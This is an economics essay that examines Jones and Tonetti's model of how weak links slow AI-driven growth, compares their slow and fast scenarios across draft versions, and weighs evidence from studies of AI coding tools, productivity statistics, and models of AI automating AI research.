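These two figures don't fit together. To gain 13% in 40 years, the economy has to grow an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the trend. If growth speeds up gradually from 2.0%, it must already be about 2.6% by 2060, so it can't be 2.5% in 2075. The 13% is probably the gain by 2075, which would make the gain by 2060 only 6% or 7%. The other points on the March charts support this reading, because growth of 2.2% in 2050 and 2.9% in 2100 would produce almost exactly the 3% and 35% income gains shown for those years.

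Jones's essay, in 冷眸's translation, covers the next 25 to 30 years. Over that period, growth in the slow case rises by about 0.2 percentage points.

Even this small acceleration may have little to do with AI. At the start, total output grows by 3% a year, 2% from income per person and 1% from population. Research spending also grows by 3% a year, the rate needed to keep the stock of ideas growing by 1% a year. On its own, the loop would therefore neither speed up nor slow down.

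Growth rises because the drag from Z, the other sources of productivity, fades from 0.6 points a year to zero. Removing the drag adds 0.6 points to growth even before any feedback, which is more than the entire 0.5-point acceleration by 2075. If the drag stayed at 0.6 points, growth in Jones and Tonetti's equations would stay close to 2% for the rest of the century. A permanent drag would also be a strange assumption, since the economy would have to get worse at something forever. But they didn't measure how quickly the drag fades, and the slow case depends on that speed.

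In the slow case, growth accelerates to less than 3% around the end of this century, which is on the scale of the Industrial Revolution when measured against year-to-year variation in growth. In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) reports that growth in British income per person rose fifteenfold, from about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 to about 1.02% by 1850. But early growth was so erratic that single years at ten times the long-run average were relatively common. Clancy finds that an acceleration equally large relative to year-to-year variation would take the richest economies today to about 2.8%.

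### Why do the three endings look the same for so long?

In the slow case, growth follows practically the same path for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever, keep a share that shrinks toward zero, or lose every task.

The endings differ only in how good machines eventually become at the hardest tasks, and the economy is still far from reaching those tasks. People do 19% of tasks at the start. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people's share falls to 3% after about 109 years, or somewhat sooner if automation speeds up. In the model's ability curve, assuming that people keep the last 3% changes machines' relative ability at the tasks now switching by less than 0.1%. Firms facing that curve would therefore make practically the same choices today whichever ending followed.

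Today's growth data therefore contain almost no information about the ending. They can barely show whether growth is accelerating. If growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by 2 percentage points, a 20-year average is uncertain by about 0.9 points in either direction, which is several times the acceleration by 2050 in the slow case. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, sums up the January version of these results by saying that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

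In the fast case, automation reaches the last human tasks within a few decades, so the possible endings diverge much sooner. The fast case would also be easy to distinguish from the slow one, because several years of 4% or 6% growth would stand out even in noisy data.

### The fast case

Growth in the fast case exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks.

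By 2040, income is 2.4 times what steady 2% growth would have produced. Someone earning $50,000 in 2020 would earn about $178,000, compared with $74,000 with steady growth.

These dates assume that the economy starts improving like the computer industry in 2020. Growth is 2% now, so reaching 6% by 2030 would mean tripling it in little more than three years. If the economy instead started improving that way at the beginning of 2027, every date would be seven years later, so growth would pass 6% by 2037 and income would become infinite before 2067.

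The fast case also includes only part of the computer industry's growth. Much of that industry's 12.8% annual TFP growth may have been baseline growth, such as better chips. Jones and Tonetti apply the industry's 9.5-point gap between machines and people but keep the economy's baseline growth at −0.1%. TFP in the fast case therefore initially grows 3.4% a year (−0.1 + 0.371 × 9.5), about a quarter of the computer industry's rate.

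That may be a sensible choice, since there is no obvious reason for haircuts to improve the way chips did. But it means the fast case isn't an upper limit on how much AI could raise growth. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because he expects automation to happen earlier than in either case.

### Why does an explosion take decades?

Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the time until income becomes infinite, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth), comes from a simplified equation in which a single quantity grows faster as it gets larger. In the fast case, where Φ is 2.06, the formula gives about 23 years.

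Even with feedback twice as strong as an explosion requires, the acceleration takes two decades, because growth starts at only a few percent a year. If growth started at the actual US rate of 2%, the same feedback would take 47 years.

The full simulation takes nearly 40 years from its 4.2% start, so the formula greatly underestimates the time needed. Jones and Tonetti call the formula a rough approximation because it tracks one quantity, while their model tracks two, ideas and capital. The formula also assumes that new ideas take full effect immediately, but in the model this takes time.

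The delay is visible in the first year. Output grows by 5.2%, so research spending does too. Three points of that growth only keep ideas growing at their old rate. The other 2.2 points raise that rate by 2.2%, from 1.00% to about 1.02%. After ten years it is still only about 1.25%. Capital also lags behind output, growing by 3% in the first year.

### What does infinite income mean?

In the simplified equation, most of the increase comes at the very end:

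| Time left before infinity | Income compared with the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 1.9 times | 8% |
| 2 years | 9 times | 42% |
| 12 weeks | 77 times | 420% |
| 8 days | 680 times | 4,200% |

*Calculated from the simplified equation, with Φ = 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%.*

Income doubles only after half of the time has passed. It would then have to rise almost ninefold in the roughly ten weeks between the last two rows. Nobody can build power stations and factories that quickly, so the equation stops describing a possible economy well before the final date.

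The explosion date is informative even though infinite income is not a forecast of unlimited goods, because the model reaches very high incomes at almost the same time as infinite ones. In the table, an economy that hit a physical limit at nine times its starting income would reach that limit only about two years before the explosion date. "Infinite before 2060" is best read as a claim that incomes will be many times higher by the 2050s if AI makes every industry's machines improve this fast and nothing else gets in the way.

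Earlier parts of the path are easier to take literally. Several economies have grown by 8% to 10% a year for long periods, although they were catching up with richer countries by adopting existing technology.

### How the results moved between drafts

The simulated figures changed in every version between January and May:

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow case, growth at the start | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
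| Slow case, growth in 2075 | about 2.9% | 2.5% | about 2.6% |
| Fast case, growth at the start | none | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Fast case, growth in 2030 | none | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Fast case, growth in 2040 | none | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Fast case, income in 2050 relative to the 2% trend | none | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

*Not every point on the charts has a printed year. Where it is missing, the year is the one that makes the growth and income figures agree.*

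Jones and Tonetti's January draft used a single calibration, based on private business, with σ at 0.5. In that simulation, output was 4% above its initial trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. Jones showed these paths in his February slides, and Coey cited the 4% figure on 11 March, less than three weeks before the next draft replaced it.

Both percentages are gains over the January trend, which was only 1.4% a year. At that rate, income grows by 32% in 20 years, and the extra 4% brings the total to 37%. Steady growth of 2%, the familiar US trend, would give 49%. Despite two decades of AI and accelerating growth, the January economy was therefore about 8% poorer in 2040 than if the US trend had continued. It was still 6% poorer in 2060.

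Growth started low in the January draft because the drag from other sources of productivity was larger, at 1.5 points a year instead of 0.6, and because the economy began with more capital relative to output, so the same investment rate made capital grow more slowly. As in the March draft, the fading drag then pushed growth up. This is why the January draft shows a larger gain over its own trend than the March draft, even though people end up with less income in it.

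Changing σ had a larger effect on the distant future. With σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti set the gap between machines and people at 5.0 points a year, and Φ came out at 1.40. Growth in the baseline case exploded after about 178 years, by the rough formula. Lowering σ to 0.3 reduced the gap to 3.6 points and Φ to 0.95, so growth no longer exploded.

The January draft also included a variant, which Jones and Tonetti dropped in March, where AI gives research productivity a one-time, permanent boost of 25% on top of the automation already in the model. Output in 2040 was then 22% above the initial trend instead of 4%, and annual growth over those 20 years was about a percentage point higher. The 25% boost is modest compared with the 44% by which Benjamin Jones estimates infinitely capable AI could speed up research without taking over any human research tasks. So the small early gains in the slow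 case depend on research not getting even a moderate boost beyond the historical pattern.

By 1 May, when Jones spoke at the Stanford reunion, the slow case had barely changed, but the fast case was faster and had a new name, "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of transistor density. The 13% growth by 2040 that Bayesian Investor cited in July also appears in these slides. Between March and May, the fast case's starting rate rose by only half a percentage point, but its income in 2050 tripled. Small revisions have large effects when growth feeds on itself, so the fast case's dates could easily be off by several years even if the model is right.

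### What do weak links tame?

Jones and Tonetti gave the paper the subtitle *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* in January and kept it through the November issue. "Tame" fairly describes the next 75 years in the slow case, when growth stays below 3%, but it describes the long run less well. In the March version, growth doesn't explode if its Φ of 0.95 is right, but it rises toward 19% a year, and it still explodes in the ending where machines take over every task.

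In the fast case, weak links only delay the explosion. Growth still reaches nearly 10% by 2040, or 13% in the May slides, which would transform the economy within one career. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Even with weak links, the fast case comes close to that threshold, and the version in the May slides exceeds it.

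In the March version, one economy reaches 2.5% growth in 2075 and the other has infinite income before 2060 because machines improve faster in the second. Weak links can't explain the difference, since σ is the same in both cases. They restrain growth only as long as machines improve at roughly their historical pace. With the other March values unchanged, growth in the baseline case explodes once machines improve about 3.9 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6.

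A gap halfway between the two cases, 6.5 points, gives initial growth of about 3.1% and a Φ of 1.5. The rough formula then puts infinite income about 64 years away, and the full model would probably put it later. If the future is a mix of the two cases, as Jones and Tonetti expect, most people now in mid-career wouldn't live to see the explosion their model predicts, but their grandchildren might.

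Jones describes the result similarly in his May slides: "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and argues that changes can be just as large over 30 years as over five.

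## Do weak links show up in what AI has done so far?

Nobody can check Jones and Tonetti's simulations for decades. But if weak links matter, then wherever AI has taken over a lot of work, it should already have sped up individual tasks far more than it has raised finished output. Software is the best place to look, because AI has automated it fastest and programmers leave a record of almost every step.

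### From lines of code to releases

Programmers write lines of code in files and save related changes together as a *commit*. One or more commits make up a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. Now and then, someone packages the project as a *release*, a numbered version for people to use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through these steps on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools and when. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed over 30 weeks. The one-year gap made it less likely that the comparison developers were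 using the same kind of tool without the researchers knowing.

The study covers three kinds of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and hand back a finished pull request.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
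| Files changed | 51% | 187% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | about 30% |

*Effect 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.*

The gains shrink at almost every step, as we would expect if weak links matter. But the last column adds up effects on different people, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so no single group of developers gained 180%.

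People often adopt a new tool just before they start a busy project, which could exaggerate the gains. To check for this, Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at two products without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, showed no lasting gain. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, settled at about 23% more commits, far below the 109% for supervised agents.

To estimate how strong the bottleneck is, they treat each step as a CES function of the previous step's output and the human effort still needed. An elasticity of 0.25 fits the autocomplete figures best, between the 0.2 and 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti have used for the whole economy. With this elasticity, the 228% increase in code should raise releases by 9.1%, and infinitely fast code-writing would raise them by only 9.5%.

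That ceiling is low, but it rises when AI also helps with later steps. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, well above the ceiling, probably because they help with steps such as preparing pull requests.

The estimate of 0.25 is rough because it comes from fitting two parameters to five numbers and assumes that every step has the same elasticity. It also treats every release as the same amount of output. Many projects publish on a schedule, and a monthly release with twice as many new features still counts as one. If releases have become larger, output has grown by more than 30% and the bottleneck is weaker than estimated.

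The sample for releases also leaves out anyone who had no release in the 11 weeks before adopting a tool. That excludes most developers, including people who shipped their first product with AI's help. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but barely changed among users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's supervised agent.

App store data give some idea of whether people use the extra software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

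This is weaker evidence for a bottleneck in production. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, so total downloads might not rise even if the number of good apps doubled. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

### What happens when people can't keep up with reviews?

Demirer, Musolff and Yang infer from the shrinking gains that human work such as review is holding back output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents a review bottleneck forming at one company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, with the average active developer going from 21 pull requests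 a month to 44.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, they estimated a 46% gain from AI. Other statistical methods they tried gave much lower estimates, so the exact size is uncertain. Developers had chosen when to start using AI, and the company was a favorable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. In code from before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12%, too small to rule out chance.

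The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, but its pool of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

So review was a weak link, and the company dealt with it mainly by automating it. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this, but in their historical estimates machines take over less than 2% of the remaining human tasks a year. In this case, AI took over a large part of an important task in well under two years, though at one company that was trying hard to use it.

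This may have removed the bottleneck or only hidden it, depending on how good the AI reviews are. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. That rules out a sudden collapse in quality. But people undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were checking the code. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can also take years to cause trouble.

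When people did review AI-written changes, they took about 20% longer to approve them than to approve other changes of similar size by the same developer. This is also consistent with a bottleneck, although the AI-written changes may have been more complicated in ways the comparison didn't capture.

Human review has declined less elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI projects of 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. But among heavy users whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from around 50% to below 30%. So the shift at the company in He and colleagues' study may be an early example of what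 happens when AI writes most of the code.

The doubling of pull requests in the study by He and colleagues is compatible with the 30% rise in releases that Demirer, Musolff and Yang find, because the two figures measure different steps. They find an even larger increase in pull requests, about 150%. The study by He and colleagues doesn't measure how much more the company's customers got, so it can't show whether automating review let the gains reach them.

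### Why the order of tasks matters

AI may do well in programming partly because it can do several steps in a row. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the gains from AI depend on how many steps in a workflow suit it and where in the workflow those steps come.

In their model, making a product requires a fixed sequence of essential steps. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the result, but when it does several neighboring steps as a *chain*, the person checks only the last one.

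Suppose three steps take a person an hour each. AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and a person needs 30 minutes to check its work, whether the check covers one step or all three. If the result is wrong, AI starts again. When the steps are next to each other, AI can do all three before a person checks the result. It gets all three right 73% of the time, so the person needs an average of 1.37 checks, or 41 minutes, and AI saves 139 minutes. If the steps are scattered among others that people must do, a person has to check each one separately. That takes 100 minutes on average, so AI saves only 80.

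Chaining can also make it worthwhile to give AI a step that people do better. If a person could do the middle step in 20 minutes, that would be faster than checking AI's attempt. But having a person do it would break the chain, so the three steps would take 87 minutes instead of 41.

AI has to be reliable to save time on a long chain of steps. If it got each step right only half the time, the chain would take 240 minutes, longer than doing everything by hand. Better AI may therefore bring little benefit until it is reliable enough for a firm to reorganize a whole job around it, at which point the benefit could jump. Jones and Tonetti's model rules out this kind of jump because firms in it automate one task at a time. If AI is just short of the reliability needed in many jobs, its small gains today are a poor guide to later gains.

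Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested the idea with a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, ratings of how well AI suits them, and Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. They had a GPT model put the tasks in order. AI use did occur in clusters. Among occupations with the same share of tasks that suit AI, people used AI for fewer of those tasks when they were more scattered. Lecturers, for example, can hand AI a whole block of preparation, while tutors keep switching between explaining and finding out what the student has misunderstood.

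The best evidence comes from comparing similar tasks in different occupations. AI was more likely to do a task in occupations where it also did the neighboring tasks. This fits chaining, but workers in some occupations may be keener to use AI and would use it for neighboring tasks anyway. The order of the tasks is uncertain for the same reason that ChatGPT's estimates of past automation are.

Chaining also complicates the choice of σ. In Demirer, Horton and colleagues' model, no step within a firm can make up for another, so σ is zero for each firm. But firms use AI in different ways, and adding them together can give a higher σ for the whole economy. A severe bottleneck inside software companies therefore doesn't imply an equally severe one in the national economy.

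### Can we see AI in the productivity figures?

*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, NBER working paper, September 2026) addresses how much AI affects the economy through software engineering. Jones and Tonetti's production function suggests this effect would be hard to see. If software is 2% of GDP and its output rises by 30%, as releases did, GDP rises by about 0.4% at σ = 0.3. If software output rose by 180%, as commits did, GDP would rise by 0.8%. Spread over two years, the difference between a severe bottleneck and none would be only about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year.

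Quarterly GDP moves much more than that for other reasons. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The agency's first estimate, in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), was 3.4%, so the revision alone was more than four times as large as the effect we would be looking for. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that growth went from 0.1% in early 2025 to 4% in the following quarter and 0.2% at the end of the year.

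Productivity (output per hour of work) is a better measure because working more hours doesn't by itself raise it. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth of 3.6% for businesses outside farming, but only 0.3% for manufacturing. These figures came out before the upward revision to GDP, which probably raises the first one. But a single quarter is noisy here too. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to its average since the late 1940s.

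A year of 2.1% growth is evidence that the United States isn't yet on Jones and Tonetti's fast path, where income per person starts out growing at 4.2%. But it is consistent with both their slow path, which starts at 2.0%, and an economy where AI has no effect. AI could also be adding to productivity while something else reduces it.

Strong GDP growth could also come from building AI rather than using it. A new data center adds to GDP during construction, before anyone uses its computers. Later, it can raise output per hour simply because the economy has more capital. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, reports that sales to American consumers and private investors grew 5.8% in the third quarter, even faster than GDP. This measure includes imported goods, so buying foreign chips raises it without raising American production. Chinn cites forecasts of 2.9% growth in both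 measures for the fourth quarter.

### Weak links, slow adoption or poor measurement?

If AI makes tasks much faster but output hardly rises, the cause could be weak links, but few people may be using AI yet, or we may be measuring the wrong things. Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that whether people adopt AI depends on different factors from how much they benefit once they have it. A trial may therefore find a large benefit that won't show up in the economy for years.

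Slow adoption can't fully explain the gap in software, because Demirer, Musolff and Yang measure both commits and releases among people who already use AI. The company that He and colleagues studied marked about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written by the end of the study, and it still had too few reviewers. But adoption probably explains much of the gap between software and the national economy. Even on GitHub, Claude Code had signed only a little over 5% of public commits by early 2026.

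Adopters may also need time to change how they work. The gain at the company grew from about 50% three months after adoption to almost 100% after nine. He and colleagues associate this growth with accumulated use, but they can't separate the effect of use from that of improvements in the AI models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang think better models are the main reason. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain leveled off through the summer and fall of 2025, then rose sharply when a new model, Opus 4.5, came out in November. If they are right, releasing better tools will close more of the gap than waiting for people to learn the current ones.

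Delay may also explain the gap between commits and releases. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may ship weeks or months later, and autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025. If delay is the cause, researchers who follow the same developers for another year or two should see releases catch up with commits. If weak links are the cause, the gap should last until AI takes over more of the later steps.

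Measurement errors can make the gap between gains on tasks and growth in output look too large. Gains on tasks may be smaller than they seem, since AI often writes longer code than necessary. Quartz also describes a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. METR later found some signs of a speed-up with newer tools. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that a model that does well on a benchmark can't necessarily do the same work on the job. Output may also have grown more than the statistics show, because neither app downloads nor GDP captures the full value of free or internal software.

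AI output is especially hard to measure. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), published by the Bank of Canada, estimates that in each of 2024 and 2025, US spending on AI computing grew by over 140%, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000%, to more than 21 times its level a year earlier. These figures imply that the price of a given amount of AI output fell by nearly 90% a year. A price index that leaves out this decline would also leave out most of the growth in AI output. But if weak links matter, people get far less than 21 times the value from 21 times as much AI output, so correcting the index wouldn't necessarily reveal a boom that the statistics had missed.

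Jones and Tonetti cite computers' shrinking share of income as part of their evidence for a low σ. But spending on AI is rising much faster than the economy, even though the price of AI is falling. This doesn't prove that σ is high, because AI is taking over new tasks and much of the spending is for training future models. If AI's share of income keeps rising once the investment boom has ended and few new tasks are moving to machines, that would be evidence against a low σ.

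The most direct test would be an experiment with software teams that already write most of their code with AI. Researchers would randomly give half of the teams AI tools for review and testing as well. Over the next year or two, they would compare how many working features reach customers, how much customers value them, and how many serious faults appear. If human review is a weak link, the teams with the extra tools should ship much more, even if they write no more code. If both groups ship the same amount, the bottleneck is somewhere else, perhaps in deciding what to build or finding people who want it.

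Outside software, pay and hours could provide similar evidence. If weak links are holding back AI's effects, firms should spend a growing share of their money on whatever AI can't yet do, so demand for reviewers, testers and managers should rise relative to demand for people who mainly write code. If the cause is slow adoption, that shift shouldn't appear within firms that barely use AI. A poor price index wouldn't cause the shift in any firm.

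## Could AI automate work faster than the past suggests?

AI changed how programmers work within about two years, much faster than anything in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. Those data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they cover almost entirely machines that could each do only a narrow set of tasks. A critic can accept the history and most of the equations but still reject the forecast, because a machine that can learn almost any task may spread much faster than looms and tractors did.

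Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest form of a process at least a century old. Their fast case departs from the past by assuming that all machines improve the way computers did. Even then, machines get better at every task at the same rate and take over tasks in a fixed order, from easiest to hardest.

### Human-level robots by 2030

A blogger made this objection in detail in a July 2026 post, written after Jones spoke at the forecasting conference Manifest. The blogger thinks AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when researchers moved from systems that each learned a single task to systems whose learning carries over to other tasks. On this view, AI hadn't grown enough by 2023 to show up in the data. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at rewiring old buildings, teaching kindergarten and anything else that growth requires, and growth to reach at least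 30% a year by 2040.

The argument depends mostly on robots. The blogger claims that software is no longer the main obstacle to replacing human labor, because robots can now learn about as well as people and mainly need more computing power and data. The remaining work, on this account, is ordinary hardware engineering. To show the pace of progress, the blogger cites a chart by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, of the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and asserts that the pattern will extend to physical work.

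That extension is the weakest premise. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, where a program can often check the answer and an AI system can practice as often as its developers like. A robot has to practice in real time, and it breaks things. The blogger also cites two research projects on robot dexterity. They are decent evidence that robots can learn delicate movements, but they don't show that a robot can do an electrician's job for a whole day in a house it has never seen.

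Robots also have to be cheap. In the model, no firm would rent a robot that works as well as an electrician but costs three times as much. The economy also has to invest enough to build the robots. If machines did every task but stopped improving, then at the March draft's investment rate, growth of 30% would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.75 of output a year, compared with about 40 cents now. If the economy invested half of its output, 70 cents would be enough. So 30% growth is possible in the model, but human-level robots don't guarantee it.

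The blogger concedes that some weak links will remain after 2030, but expects them to be things like energy rather than human labor. Those weak links could still limit growth. If energy is essential and its supply can grow by only 10% a year, total output can't grow by 30% a year for long unless energy efficiency keeps rising rapidly.

The blogger also accepts that people may keep doing some work, such as dementia care, but thinks growth doesn't need it. A company that builds rockets may be able to grow without such work, but GDP counts whatever people pay for, and people ten times richer would probably still pay for someone to look after their parents. The blogger suggests dropping these tasks and keeping the rest of the model, but that isn't possible when σ is below 1, because every task is then essential.

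In the slow case, at 1.7% a year, people would still do about 3% of tasks more than a century from now. The blogger takes the slow case to mean human-level general labor arrives in the 2040s or later, so the two sides disagree even more than the blogger thinks.

### Changing the equations

In response to the January draft, Coey proposed specific changes to the model but didn't claim to have built a better one. The March draft keeps all the equations Coey wants to change, so Jones and Tonetti's replies have to come from what they say elsewhere.

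One proposal is to aim research at bottlenecks. In the model, machines' productivity at task i is

ψₖᵢ = Q^θₖ × f(i)

where a single stock of ideas, Q, improves every machine and f(i) describes how well machines suit each task. Coey expects companies to direct their research at whatever is holding them back. Each task would then need its own stock of ideas, and growth would be faster.

The incentive to improve weak links is strong. In the bakery with σ = 0.5, once the output of mixing has risen tenfold, baking accounts for 91% of costs. Making baking 1% more productive then raises total output by about 0.9%, ten times as much as the same improvement in mixing. But inventors in 1950 had the same incentive. Jones and Tonetti could reply that their measurements already include the results of research aimed at weak links, so growth would speed up only if AI made those tasks easier to improve.

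Coey also suggests adding digital workers, D, to the equation for each task:

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ + ψ_dᵢDᵢ

D grows with investment in AI and shrinks with depreciation. Coey expects this to raise growth, since the number of people grows slowly and the number of AI workers could grow faster.

Jones and Tonetti have a good answer here, because their capital already includes computers and software. The three inputs are perfect substitutes within a task, so digital workers are just a second kind of capital. Adding them matters if they are good at tasks that other machines do badly, or if their numbers grow much faster than ordinary capital, which grows by only 3% a year at the start of the slow case. Both may be true for work done on a computer, but neither helps much with tasks like rewiring a building.

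Another change to the model would let people and machines work together on a task. The current model adds their contributions, so a better machine doesn't make a worker more productive at the worker's own task. Coey suspects that machines often do help workers at bottleneck tasks, as when a nurse uses AI to spot a problem earlier. We could represent this by replacing the sum with a second CES function inside each task.

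In the short run, this would raise growth. If better tools let people improve by 1.5% a year instead of 0.5%, Φ (the strength of the model's feedback loop) would rise from 0.98 to 1.31 by Jones and Tonetti's approximation, enough for an eventual explosion. But in the long run, it could lower growth. If the nurse and the machine are both essential, machines can never take over the task, and the permanent human weak link rules out an explosion. Jones and Tonetti could also split the task into the machine's part and the nurse's part, which would bring back the original equation.

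Coey worries that AI may change numbers that are fixed in the model's idea production function, Q̇ = q̄ × R^λ × Q^φ. AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ. The slow case is very sensitive to both. For example, raising λ from 1 to just 1.1 would lift its Φ from 0.95 to 1.05.

The effect depends on which parameter AI changes, though. If AI makes every literature search twice as fast, it raises q̄, the overall productivity of research, and gives a one-time boost. To raise φ, AI would have to make ideas get harder to find more slowly than before. Search engines and scientific databases also helped researchers find earlier work, but long-run growth stayed near 2%.

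### When AI improves AI

The last of Coey's proposals is the most important for the growth explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research speeds up only through the whole economy, as ideas improve machines, machines raise output, and output funds more research. An AI system that designs a better AI system skips most of that loop. The model needs a separate stock of AI ideas, with its own idea production function, to represent this.

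In a January draft, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built such a model. AI consists of software running on chips. Researchers work on better software, better chips, and general ideas for the rest of the economy, and AI can do some fraction of the tasks in each kind of research and in ordinary production. Growth explodes if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(αβ_A) > 1

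Each f is the fraction of tasks AI can do in production (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) or general research (A). α is the labor share. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the percentage by which research effort must grow to keep ideas growing by 1%.

For general research, Davidson and colleagues set β at 3.1, close to the 3 that Jones and Tonetti's parameters imply. But they set it at about 1 for software and only 0.2 for chips. Chip research therefore gets about 15 times as much progress from extra effort as research in general. Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent this difference because it has a single stock of ideas. The value for software is less certain because diminishing returns there are hard to estimate.

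Each term in the condition is one way for better AI to produce more AI. For example, suppose AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks everywhere else:

| Where AI does the work | Tasks AI does | β | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5% | none | 0.05 |
| Software research | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| General research | 5% | 3.1 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 1.33 |

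*Calculated from the January condition, with a labor share of 60%.*

So 1% more AI capacity leads to another 1.33%, and growth explodes. Automating software research alone only just reaches the threshold, and automating a little chip research as well pushes the total past it. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account by the same researchers in World Commerce Review, states the condition in terms of money. Growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

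The wider economy matters because it pays for the chips. The cost of building a leading AI model has risen about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a single model in 2028 would cost more than 1% of US GDP. Companies could hardly sustain that spending unless AI raised output enough to pay for it.

The January draft leaves out bottlenecks by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the tasks in each sector. Under that assumption, output grows without limit if AI keeps improving without limit at just 5% of production tasks. If the elasticity is 0.3 and those tasks account for 5% of costs, Jones and Tonetti's formula caps the gain at 2.2%, or 7.6% if the freed workers and machines find equally useful work elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their explosion threshold is strikingly low and name substitution between tasks as one of the most important subjects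 for further research.

The later NBER version, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), returns to bottlenecks. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti could agree with that condition, since growth in their model also explodes when automation is fast enough. The two teams disagree about how soon automation will spread from software and chips to everything else.

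### What do AI's time horizons measure?

METR's chart of models' time horizons is the best-known evidence on how fast AI is improving. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours.

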